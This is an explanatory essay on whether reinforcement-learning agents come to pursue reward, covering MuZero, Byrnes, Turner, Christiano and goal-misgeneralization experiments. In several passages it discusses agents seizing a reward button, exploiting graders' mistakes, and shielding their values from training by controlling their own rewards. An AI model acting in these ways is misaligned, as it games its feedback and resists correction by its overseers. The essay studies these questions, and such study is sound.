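Q + c · P · √(visits to all moves from here) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average score in earlier simulations, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula for MuZero, whose search closely follows AlphaZero's. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows to about 1.29 over 800 simulations. Suppose the search has tried moves from a position 100 times in total. A move with a Q of 0.5 and a P of 0.1 that has been tried 60 times totals 0.52. Another with a Q of 0.4 and a P of 0.3 that has been tried 10 times totals 0.74, so the search explores this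 second move further despite its lower average.

The simulation stops at the first position that isn't in the tree yet, called a leaf. AlphaZero evaluates the leaf with its network rather than playing the game out from there. The search then averages this value into Q for every move on the path, from the point of view of the player making that move. If a move has averaged 0.4 over three visits and the new leaf scores 0.8, the move's Q becomes (3 × 0.4 + 0.8)/4 = 0.5. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training games, it instead picks a move at random, with probability proportional to visits.

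The only real reward is the result of the game. When a simulation reaches a finished game, AlphaZero uses the actual result, determined by the rules, instead of v. Training also uses the result, adjusting the network to reduce (z − v)², where z is the final result. In the opening, hardly any simulations reach the end of the game, so AlphaZero chooses its move based on the network's outputs.

Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors tend to cancel out when the search averages over many leaves, whereas a conventional chess engine passes the largest error up to the move it is considering. But averaging can't remove an error that all the leaves share. If the network overrates every position with an advanced pawn, AlphaZero will tend to advance its pawns.

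### MuZero and predicted rewards

MuZero plans with a learned model instead of the game's rules. One part of its network turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. Another part takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third outputs move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. MuZero scores an imagined line with the planning formula from the first section, adding the discounted rewards along the line to the discounted value of the leaf. These are all predictions, so no real reward enters the search. The search also doesn't treat the end of a game specially. It can continue past checkmate, where the network is supposed to keep predicting the same result.

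Real rewards affect MuZero only through training. It learns to predict rewards from the ones it has observed. In board games, it learns value from the final result. In Atari games, its value function is trained to match the next ten observed rewards plus the search's estimate of everything after them. With a discount factor of 0.997, that estimate has a weight of 0.997¹⁰, or 97%, so a large part of the target can be MuZero's own output.

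| | AlphaZero | MuZero, board games | MuZero, Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along an imagined line | None before the end | None before the end | Predicted |
| Score of a leaf | Learned value | Learned value | Learned value |
| Finished game inside the search | Actual result | Learned value | Learned value |
| Training target for the value | Final result | Final result | Ten observed rewards plus the search's estimate |

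On Atari games, MuZero is both a reward maximiser and a current-value planner, because it chooses actions by predicted reward and makes those predictions with its current learned evaluators. The two descriptions conflict only if an agent has another way to predict reward, such as knowing how the reward mechanism works. MuZero's training doesn't require its hidden states to represent that mechanism. If someone changed a game's scoring code, MuZero would keep playing for the old points until the new rewards had retrained it.

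Planning also matters less to MuZero's play than one might expect from its design. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it still played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone, and that using more than about 100 simulations did not improve its play further.

### A planner with desires and a process that edits them

Byrnes is concerned with agents whose world models include themselves and their reward mechanism. He thinks people may build such agents, partly because he believes the human brain works similarly. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he divides the agent into a planner that has desires and a simple process, which he calls a "little demon", that edits them. He uses "desires" to mean everything that leads the planner to choose one option over another.

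The planner begins with no desires. When something happens, the updating process compares the reward with the planner's score for the event. If the planner gave it 10 points and the reward was −5, the process lowers the score. The process has no model of the world or of what the desires are about, so it uses a rule of thumb, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. In reinforcement learning terms, the desires are the value function and the reward model, and the updating process is the learning algorithm.

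Byrnes concludes that an agent like this is generally trying to do something, but usually something other than maximising reward. The planner ranks plans by its desires, and it can only desire things that its world model represents. Which of those things it desires depends on what the updating process happened to credit. Its desires might include the agent's own reward signal, food, friendship or a tidy room. They needn't be consistent, since the same course of action can score well or badly depending on how the planner thinks of it.

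Byrnes does describe the planner and the updating process together as a reward-maximising agent, because updating keeps shifting the planner's desires towards whatever brings reward. This explains some of the wider dispute. Someone who watches an agent learn over many years may reasonably say that it maximises reward, even if it chose each plan by what it valued at the time.

If learning were perfect, the distinction would matter little in practice, but Byrnes doubts that an agent's desires would come to match its rewards in the real world, which keeps changing and offers far too many actions to try. Some actions are also irreversible, and some would destroy the agent before it could learn much from them. His argument is strongest for outcomes the agent has never experienced, and weaker for things it does every day, because the updating process has had plenty of chances to correct those desires.

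### Whether a desire for reward forms

An agent that knows about its reward signal could come to desire it. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, wanting reward and nothing else. He thinks almost all people have something like the weak drive, since they like to feel good but also care about other things, and he expects the same of agents trained this way. For a strong drive to form, the updating process would have to give credit only to the reward signal.

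Whether even a weak drive forms depends partly on timing. If credit goes mainly to whatever came just before a surprise, the reward signal is unlikely to get much of it, because it arrives with the surprise. The thought of biting into a sweet comes slightly earlier, so it is more likely to get the credit.

What an agent comes to value also depends on which predictor of reward it finds first. Suppose eating a sweet brings a reward of 1, and a child has learned to give sweets a score of 1. The prediction error is now 1 − 1 = 0, so the updating process leaves the scores unchanged. Years later the child learns that sweets cause certain signals in the brain, and that these signals predict the reward equally well. This doesn't make the signals desirable to the child, because sweets already account for the whole reward. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and relates it to blocking, an effect in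 which an animal that already has a good predictor learns little about a new one that appears alongside it.

Finally, Byrnes suggests that the updating process may favour concepts that are simple functions of what the agent senses over abstract knowledge, though he says he is still confused about how this works in the brain. Such a bias would make a desire for reward less likely if the agent knew about its reward only from reading its own documentation, but could make one more likely if the agent could sense the reward number directly.

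Such an agent could still want reward, and Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks it unwise to control a robot with a reward button, because the robot might or might not want to grab the button. He would also like developers to find the concept of reward in an agent's world model and fix its desirability at neutral, if they can work out how.

A weak drive for reward could also have large effects if the agent can get enough reward. The can-binning robot described earlier predicts a reward of 2.71 from the cans and 10 from the button, and its evaluator scores the cans at 2.71 and the button at 0. Suppose the robot adds a fraction w of the predicted reward to each score. The cans then score 2.71 + 2.71w and the button scores 10w, so the robot presses the button once w is above 0.37. If the predicted reward from the button were 1,000, a w of 0.003 would be enough. Calling a drive weak is therefore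 reassuring only if there is some limit to the reward the agent could get, or to how much extra reward can add to a plan's score.

### Demski's objections

Byrnes had earlier described the problem as being that the value function might differ from the reward function. Abram Demski objected that the two are supposed to differ. If an agent gets reward for being high up, the top of a slide brings a lot of reward but has little value, because the agent is about to slide to the bottom. The right test is whether the value function correctly adds up the future rewards that follow from the reward function and the world model. Byrnes accepted the correction and instead claimed that learned value may differ from the expected sum of future rewards.

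Demski also asked why an agent that imagines long futures would need a value function at all, when it could add up the rewards in them. Byrnes replied that it can't look those rewards up, since some depend on things that are hard to predict, such as whether a person will be pleased with the work. Demski answered that designers should give the agent direct access to the reward calculation, as in the observation-utility agents of the previous section. He thought learning the reward function was likely to cause problems, though he said the same of writing one by hand.

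Byrnes thought his agent already came close to that design. Its value function works as a utility function, judging imagined futures by present standards, and the reward function occasionally revises it from outside. The agent therefore has no automatic reason to wirehead, although it could learn to want to. Demski found this reasonable but pointed out how hard it is to give an agent evidence against the wireheading hypothesis. If a person rewards a robot for helping, the rewards are equally consistent with helping being good and with reward itself being good. Demski therefore doubted that rewards should be the only feedback people give.

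They also disagreed about whether the updating process would keep running after the agent was released. Demski noted that developers mostly train a system first and then release it. Byrnes argued that a capable agent must keep revising its values. For example, if it realises that a smaller laser would let it build a better microscope, it has to start valuing the laser. Demski thought new architectures might handle such cases without further training. If so, an agent could leave training with its desires largely settled, and later rewards would neither create nor remove a desire for reward. If Byrnes is right, an agent that knows about the updating process may also want to protect its present desires from it.

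### The salt-starved rats

In Byrnes's basic model, the planner's desires change only after a reward differs from what it predicted. An experiment on rats suggests that animals' desires can change faster than this. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever came out of the wall, with a sound, just before a tube delivered salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall came out before sugar water, and another lever predicted nothing. The rats learned to back away from the salt lever and to approach and nibble the sugar lever.

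After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never been in this state, so they had never tasted salt when they needed it. The next day the levers appeared again, this time with nothing to drink.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other levers did not change. Once their sodium levels returned to normal, they partly went back to disliking the salt lever, even though they had not tasted salt water that strong since the day of the test.

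A value function that had learned only from past rewards would have given the salt lever a low score, and nothing had happened since training to raise it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and that their brains recalculated how attractive this was given the state of their bodies. The model they use represents the body's state as a factor κ (kappa) and adds its logarithm to the learned value. Normally κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −2 and a lack of sodium raises κ to 20, the result is about −2 + 3 = +1, and the rat approaches. The factor would have to be specific to salt, since the rats treated the other levers as before.

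Byrnes explains such behaviour with a two-stage evaluator. Learned assessments predict particular consequences of a plan, such as whether it will lead to eating salt. A simpler, largely innate function then weights each prediction according to the body's current needs and combines them. An agent with this design can favour an outcome it has only ever found unpleasant. Byrnes likes the design for AI because people could redirect an agent at once by changing these weights, without retraining it. The design also partly resembles current-reward-function optimisation, since the agent judges an outcome it has only imagined by a current standard.

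*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (Stouffer and White, 2005) also supports the main finding. Rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. When neither compartment contained water, sodium-deprived rats preferred the one where they had drunk salt water, and normal rats preferred the plain-water compartment. Reversing which rats were deprived reversed the preferences.

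But in some earlier experiments that Robinson and Berridge discuss, rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it in the deprived state. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the results depend on whether there is a distinctive cue, such as a lever, that can itself become attractive. Byrnes has withdrawn his first account of the experiment, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), because he says it contains many mistakes. Its replacement, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), tries to reconcile the conflicting results. The brain mechanism is uncertain too. Robinson and Berridge found more activity in reward-related regions that use dopamine, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in one of those regions, the nucleus accumbens, did not affect the appetite for salt.

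The experiment is good evidence that an animal's evaluation can change before it feels any new reward. It is weaker evidence about planning, because approaching a lever is much simpler than comparing courses of action. It also doesn't rule out that the rats were seeking reward, since a rat that could predict how good salt would now taste would also have approached the lever.

### When means count as ends

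A value function gives high scores to means as well as ends. A high score for grinding coffee beans doesn't show whether the grinding is itself enjoyable or only a means to coffee. Byrnes thinks the brain doesn't sharply separate means from ends either. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter. After a while he wanted to take it out and would do so without knowing why.

Mixing means and ends does no harm in a planner like MuZero if its estimates are accurate, because the planner adds up the predicted rewards along a sequence of actions and counts the value only once, at the end. An agent that counts value at every step, as if it were reward, can score higher by staying close to the goal than by reaching it.

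Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how serious this can be in an environment with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the means state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal state, where it gets a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

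With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full circuit lasts 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or 1.12 per step, which is the best any policy can do. Staying at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. The value of a state is the total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average of 1.12 per step. The value of the means relative to the common state is (−1 − 1.12) + (20 − 1.12) = 16.76, nearly as high as that of the goal. The last column of the table shows a reward function that is 80% true reward and 20% value.

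| State | True reward | Value | Reward with 20% value mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 16.76 | 2.55 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.78 |

Under the mixed reward function, going round the circuit earns 1.31 per step and staying at the means earns 2.55, so an agent that maximises the mixed reward will stay at the means for ever, with a true reward of −1 per step. With these numbers, the agent gets stuck once value makes up about 13% of the mixture. If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

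Value can get into a reward function when developers train it on people's choices. Suppose a person compares two short clips that start in the same state and prefers the one that ends in a more promising position. A common method of reward learning assumes that people judge clips only by the rewards within them, so it counts the better position as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent with this reward function gets stuck at the means for almost any M above 1 when ε is small. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

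Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers trained on a learned reward function. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, which suggests that the function was rewarding progress towards the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It might keep prompting short periods of restraint and never build up to the longer ones needed for a cure, because a cured patient would bring no further reward.

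The theorem about small shares of value covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings. The fault they describe also lies in the reward function, so it affects reward maximisers at least as much as current-value planners. A planner that wrongly stayed at the means while receiving the true reward would get 2.12 less than the long-run average at every step, and temporal-difference learning would steadily lower the value of staying. With the mixed reward, the agent gets the 2.55 per step that it has come to expect, so there is no error for learning to correct.

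## 2022: The argument that reinforcement does not create a wish for reward

Byrnes's model has a planner and a separate process that edits the planner's desires, but many agents have no built-in planner, only a policy network that training adjusts directly. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on reinforcement learning theory, argues that we should not expect such agents to pursue reward. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Turner thinks the main lessons also apply to agents with world models, although the design would affect which values they acquire. He accepts that AIXI maximises reward but knows of no trained system that would become AIXI if it kept improving.

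### What Turner denies

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would choose to get the reward for eating pizza without eating any, rather than eat the pizza and get no reward. The definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so an agent can meet it without representing reward at all. A robot that had pressed its reward button so often that pressing became a reflex would be a reward optimizer in this sense, but not a reward maximiser, because it wouldn't be comparing plans by the reward they bring.

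The first of the essay's two claims is that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. An agent could still want reward only as a means to something else (so not intrinsically) or have a weaker liking for it (so not primarily). Turner expects capable agents to have that weaker liking.

Turner also claims that reward is not a kind of utility function. If a robot gets a reward of 1 for putting away rubbish, he reads the number as part of a reinforcement schedule that strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up, rather than as a measure of how good a tidy room is. Reward shaping fits this reading. Designers give small extra rewards for progress, such as approaching the bin, because this speeds up learning, not because they care where the robot stands. Designers can still make a reward function serve as a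 utility function by building an agent that consults it, as they would for a current-reward-function agent, but Turner argues that ordinary training doesn't do this.

The claims are separate, since an agent could come to want reward even if that reward never expressed anyone's idea of a good outcome. People also confuse claims about training with claims about trained agents. Turner describes challenging Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which Bengio seemed to say that trained policies maximise reward by default, even in situations unlike their training. Another reader suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for such policies. Turner disagreed but found Bengio's overall position unclear.

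### What reward does in the update

The mathematics of policy gradients shows where reward enters. Let θ stand for all the weights of the policy network, τ for one episode, and R(τ) for the total reward in it. Training tries to increase the average reward,

J(θ) = Σ(τ) p(τ; θ) · R(τ)

where p(τ; θ) is the probability of the episode under the current weights. To find out which way to move the weights, one needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which gives the effect on J of a small change to each weight. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the standard steps. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

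∇J(θ) = average over episodes of R(τ) · ∇log p(τ; θ)

The log-probability of an episode is a sum of three parts: the log-probability of the starting state, of each action the policy took, and of each response from the environment. Only the actions depend on the weights, so the other parts drop out:

∇J(θ) = average of R(τ) · [∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …]

π(a|s) is the probability of the policy taking action a in state s. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this kind, runs some episodes and moves the weights in the direction of this average. Each bracket contains the change to the weights that would make the actions in that episode more probable, and the reward determines the size of that change. The network chooses its actions before this update, and the formula does not require it to represent or predict R.

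Most current methods replace the raw reward with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the value of that state. An action becomes more probable if it turns out better than usual and less probable if it turns out worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against mistaking the subtracted baseline, V(s), for a penalty or an additional reward. Subtracting it does not change the average direction of the updates. The advantage weights the policy's update, while the critic that supplies V has a separate training loss.

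The robot with the cans and the button shows the effect. Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability p that it presses the button, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and that otherwise it bins three cans. The cans bring 2.71 and the button brings 10. With learning rate η, the updates are

after a press: θ rises by η · 10 · (1 − p)

after binning the cans: θ falls by η · 2.71 · p

If p starts at 0.001, a press raises θ by 9.99η and a round of cans lowers it by 0.0027η. On average, θ rises by about 0.0073η per episode, so following the true gradient would make pressing more likely. But until a robot presses the button, its updates are all small decreases. After 1,000 episodes, more than a third of robots trained this way would still not have pressed it. If η is 0.1, a first press almost triples the chance of another.

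So the policy-gradient formula doesn't prevent an agent from learning to press the button, or from using reward as an input to its choices. Suppose a network without memory learns that the left of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the right gives none. If someone swaps the levers after training, the network keeps pulling the left one. Now suppose a network with memory can see its past rewards, and the levers change places many times during training. It can learn to switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, and it will do so even after its weights stop changing. A model-free training method can therefore produce a policy that looks for reward, provided the policy can observe reward and training makes that information useful.

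### Only existing computations can get the credit

Turner's main argument uses the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite. Those thoughts were probably about the friends, the nearby pizza shop and the slice on the plate. Receiving reward does not by itself create thoughts about reward. If the person was already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment could strengthen that thought too, and enough repetition would lead towards wireheading.

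Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to remove the word's pleasant associations. In Turner's example, a person presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later learns what the button does, so it can predict that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press it again. Turner sees no reason why the robot would want that, when only its thoughts about rubbish have ever been strengthened. Turner compares the objection that the robot could have thought early on, "if this brings reward, do it", to saying that a robot in a blue room could have thought, "if this leads to a blue wall, do it", when nobody expects robots to end up seeking blue walls.

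The comparison with the wall isn't quite fair. Unlike the wall's colour, reward varies with how well the robot does, so a computation that predicts reward can help the robot choose better actions. Turner is right, though, that an ability to predict reward wouldn't be reinforced if the robot didn't use it.

Networks start out with random weights, so if training could strengthen only ready-made computations, it could never produce anything new. Turner's essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. To fix this, Turner changed the essay in November 2022 to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which shapes the network's computations. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked why Turner wasn't equally surprised that the language model GPT-3 came to process the meaning of words, when it must have started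 with only statistical associations.

Turner replied that a network will mostly learn to represent the things it deals with. If training rewards an agent for moving right towards the exit of a maze but not for moving right into a wall, the agent has to tell exits from walls, but it doesn't have to represent the computer memory that stores its reward. This argument works well for an agent that sees only mazes, but less well where knowing how the reward is calculated would help the agent choose.

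### Agents do not try everything

Some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proved to converge on the policy with the highest return. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of states and repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its neighbours. If a distant state has an enormous reward, its neighbours gain value first, then their neighbours, until the value reaches the agent's current state. Turner points out that if such a theorem applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug.

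The theorems assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, or that the algorithm can work out the results without trying them. A robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself, so designers would not make a capable robot explore that way. Turner concludes that the theorems give no reason to expect wireheading. He is right, but this only removes an argument that agents optimise reward. An agent can still find a way to get reward without doing the task, even if nothing guarantees that it will.

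In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Christiano objected that limited exploration doesn't explain why an agent would learn to pursue the task. The agent would learn this only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. If the two differ in ordinary training, the agent doesn't need unusual exploration to learn the difference.

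Byrnes answered that reward and the task might match closely in the first examples. The agent could then come to want the task, reward or both, and he thought it hard to predict which. If it mainly wanted the task and understood its own situation, it might deliberately avoid cases where the two diverged, much as he avoids addictive drugs. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if the only large mismatch was something like seizing control of the reward, but less so if small mismatches were everywhere. For example, when people grade an AI's work, the AI can nearly always earn slightly more reward by predicting their reactions.

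Suppose people grade an agent's answers to 100 questions, and a popular misconception leads them to mark the wrong answer as right on two of them. A policy that always gives the true answer gets an average reward of 0.98 per question, and one that predicts the graders gets 1. The agent can find this out without trying anything unusual, because the two questions are part of its normal training. Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward need not decide which policy training produces. For instance, regularisation, which penalises some sets of weights more than others, could favour the policy that gets less reward.

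### Selecting for reward and for what comes with it

Turner also rejects the common argument that training will produce an agent that pursues reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they pass on, so Turner says the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people spend their lives trying to maximise it.

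One counterexample shows that selection for something doesn't always produce a pursuit of it, but not how often it does. Christiano thought that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it. He also doubted that human behaviour is much of a guide to reinforcement learning, since a lot more seems to be going on in the brain. Byrnes thought the comparison with genetic fitness was irrelevant, because what matters for a person's learning is the brain's own reward function, which concerns things like hunger and friendship.

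Turner argues more specifically that selection acts equally on everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, training selects for reaching the goal as strongly as for getting reward. If the goal is also the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Reward optimisers therefore have no advantage over agents that pursue the goal or red objects.

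Christiano replied that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, at least in a system that understands the world well. He considered this a strong initial reason to expect training to find the first policy. He is right about the grading example, because the policy that predicts the graders earns 2% more reward. Turner's reasoning holds exactly only when reward and task never diverge in training. Even then, the two policies score equally, so the outcome will depend on whatever else favours one kind of computation over another in that network.

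Byrnes said he would have softened the essay's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". But parts of the essay are already that cautious. Turner writes that he can't rule out agents that strongly value reward, and claims only that training does not inevitably produce them.

### Refusing the button

The last argument applies to agents that already care about a task and understand how training works. An agent that wants rubbish put away can foresee that pressing the reward button would train it to want button presses and that it would then put away less rubbish, so it doesn't press the button. Turner suspects that this is why most people don't seek out the most intense pleasures available, since they care about things like their dogs and don't want to stop caring about them.

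The realistic agent from 2016 reasoned the same way, judging a change to its goals by its present ones. But that agent had its goals by definition, while Turner's has to learn to care about the task before it learns what the button does. It could press the button by accident early in training, so Turner would keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects. The argument therefore depends on the order of events, because an agent that got used to the button first would have the same reason to protect its liking for the button.

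Turner also described an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. It predicts that eating the blueberry would train it to pursue blueberries, so it stays out of the maze and keeps its preference for raspberries. The commenter Jacob Cannell found this combination of abilities bizarre. He argued that an agent that could predict how training would change it could also predict the larger reward, and would pursue it. He was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, would go for the blueberry.

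Neither side tested this. A current-value planner could predict a reward of 100 for the blueberry and still give it a low score, as the can-binning robot does with its button. Turner's agent also needs enough control over its own training to avoid the blueberry every time, but many training methods make agents take random actions now and then.

An agent may also seek reward to protect its values. If training strengthens the whole policy whenever it scores well, an agent that loves raspberries might collect blueberries during training so that its policy survives. But if training strengthens only the particular thoughts behind each success, collecting blueberries would put its love of raspberries at risk. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped inspire the essay, remarked that even an agent with no interest in reward might want to control its reward button to prevent unwanted changes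 to its values.

### People who care about pleasure

Humans are a difficult case for Turner's first claim. He accepts that some people care strongly about something like reward and that many care about it a little, and he calls this the best remaining evidence that trained agents might value reward. He also thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without eating it than eat pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry and needed the calories.

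This is almost the choice Turner uses to define a reward optimiser. Someone could take the pleasure here and still refuse to give up their children or their work for it, so the example doesn't show that most people are reward optimisers in general. It does show that whether someone optimises for reward can vary with the task, which a single label for the whole agent would hide. Turner also warns that he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the signals that drive learning in the brain. If they differ, valuing pleasure is not the same as valuing reward in the technical sense.

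### Experiments on misplaced goals

Experiments from the same period tested what agents pursue when a familiar sign of reward no longer leads to it. In the CoinRun study, a 2022 conference paper, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels before the researchers moved the coin from its usual place.

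Agents that ignored the moved coin still picked it up quite often, because it lay in their way. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with the same amount of training, found that an agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent that acted as if the coin were invisible would have got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent can therefore succeed in nearly 60% of levels while being almost completely indifferent to the coin, the only source of reward.

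Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected further examples. The table shows a selection from both groups.

| Source | In training | In the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | The agent went to the corner |
| Langosco and colleagues | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | It chose the gem 89% of the time |
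| Langosco and colleagues | Reward for opening chests, with keys scarce | Keys plentiful | It collected every key before opening the last chests |
| Shah and colleagues | Reward for apples, with monsters about | Monsters gone after a while | It kept collecting shields |
| Shah and colleagues | A guide that visits coloured spheres in the right order | A guide that visits them in the wrong order | It followed the guide and lost reward |

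The experiments also bear on the dispute about small mismatches between reward and task. A few misplaced coins in training made the CoinRun agents go for the coin far more often, which supports Christiano and Finnveden. But in the maze, when Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The agent with the shields received some reward for apples but none for shields, so its training contained the information needed to tell means from ends. It had trained only in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. Agents trained in 100-step episodes stopped overvaluing shields.

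The mismatch between the actor's moves and the critic's values in CoinRun fits the mathematics above, in which the critic's estimate scales the actor's updates but is not used to choose its actions. If the actor had chosen moves by the critic's values, it would have stopped at the permeable wall or gone back to it.

Unlike the agents in most of these tests, the agent with the guide could tell when its habits no longer earned reward, because its observations included its past rewards. Shah and colleagues took it from another group, who had trained it to visit the spheres in an order it had to discover. Following a reliable guide was an easy way to do this. When the guide was wrong, a reward-seeking agent should have noticed its reward falling and tried another order. This agent kept following the guide and lost more and more reward, although standing still or moving at random would usually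 have scored 0 or 1.

This is stronger evidence than the coin result against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically makes agents pursue reward. The agent had the information and could navigate well enough to use it. But in training it could nearly always succeed by copying the guide, so it may never have learned to treat falling reward as a reason to change its behaviour. The network with memory and two levers learns this because its training requires it.

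None of the experiments offered the choice in Turner's definition. The coin was both the task and the source of reward, so an agent that ran past it missed both. The results therefore show that training on a correct reward can produce an agent that pursues neither the task nor the reward. They can't show what an agent would do if it could get the reward without doing the task, and the agents didn't need to understand how rewards reached them.

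They also leave open how the networks made their choices. Shah and colleagues say that their definition of a goal doesn't require a network to represent that goal or desire it. Langosco and colleagues estimate whether an agent's path is better explained by its heading for some goal or by its following a fixed rule. They checked the method on paths they had scripted themselves. It gave the goal explanation a probability of 0.9999 for paths to a goal's old location and 0.067 for paths that mostly wandered at random. Even a perfect score would identify only where an agent was heading and wouldn't explain why it was heading there.

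### Varied tasks and pretrained models

Turner named two conditions that might change his conclusion. One is a wide range of training tasks. If an agent is trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, a computation concerned with reward itself could be reinforced by both tasks, while one specific to mazes would be reinforced only by mazes. Turner added that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, and that a wish for reward is only one of the motives that would lead an agent to do them.

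*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, explores this possibility with a toy model. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to become dominant, even if the agent rarely reasons that way at first. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more variety it needs, and the boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. A rough calculation makes this trade-off plausible. Suppose an agent thinks about reward in one attempt out of 1,000, whatever the task, and uses a task-specific habit every time that task comes up. If each use receives equal credit, then with 1,000 tasks the thought about reward initially gains as much in total as each habit does. This assumes that thinking about reward works equally well on every task and that the network uses the same computation for all of them, but real training might satisfy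 neither assumption.

The other condition is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including explanations of rewards, exams and graders, before reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse how this would change the computations that reinforcement learning starts from. In a note added to the essay in 2025, he conceded that he hadn't understood that pretraining would make thoughts about reward possible early in reinforcement learning, and that learning from human feedback might well strengthen them. He thought the question now had to be settled by evidence.

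This concession weakens his main argument more than the others do. A robot that has only thought about rubbish has no thoughts about reward to strengthen, but a language model can already work out what a grader wants when reinforcement learning begins. It can equally well work out what the user wants, so pretraining makes both motives possible. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) illustrates how much the outcome may depend on the agent's starting point. In these models, training can widen the lead of strategies that the agent tries early. The reward also doesn't determine how the agent reasons, because two lines of thought that end in the same answer earn the same score.

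## Late 2022 and 2023: Wanting a high score for the plan, or wanting what the score is about

An agent that doesn't care about its reward signal could still care too much about the score its own evaluator gives to plans. In late 2022 Turner, writing partly with Garrett Baker, argued that developers should not build such agents. Several AI safety proposals had one part of a system (the actor) suggest plans and another part (the grader) rate them, with the actor motivated to get high ratings. Turner thought this design would fail even for a task as simple as picking five flowers.

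### Diamonds and ratings for diamonds

Developers who want an AI to make as many diamonds as possible might build an agent that searches for plans that some procedure rates as likely to produce many diamonds. Turner calls an agent a grader-optimizer if it mainly or only tries to increase the output of such a procedure. The procedure could be a learned model, a simulated person, or an imaginary test, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it for a while. The definition concerns what the trained agent wants, so grading an agent during training doesn't by itself make it a grader-optimizer.

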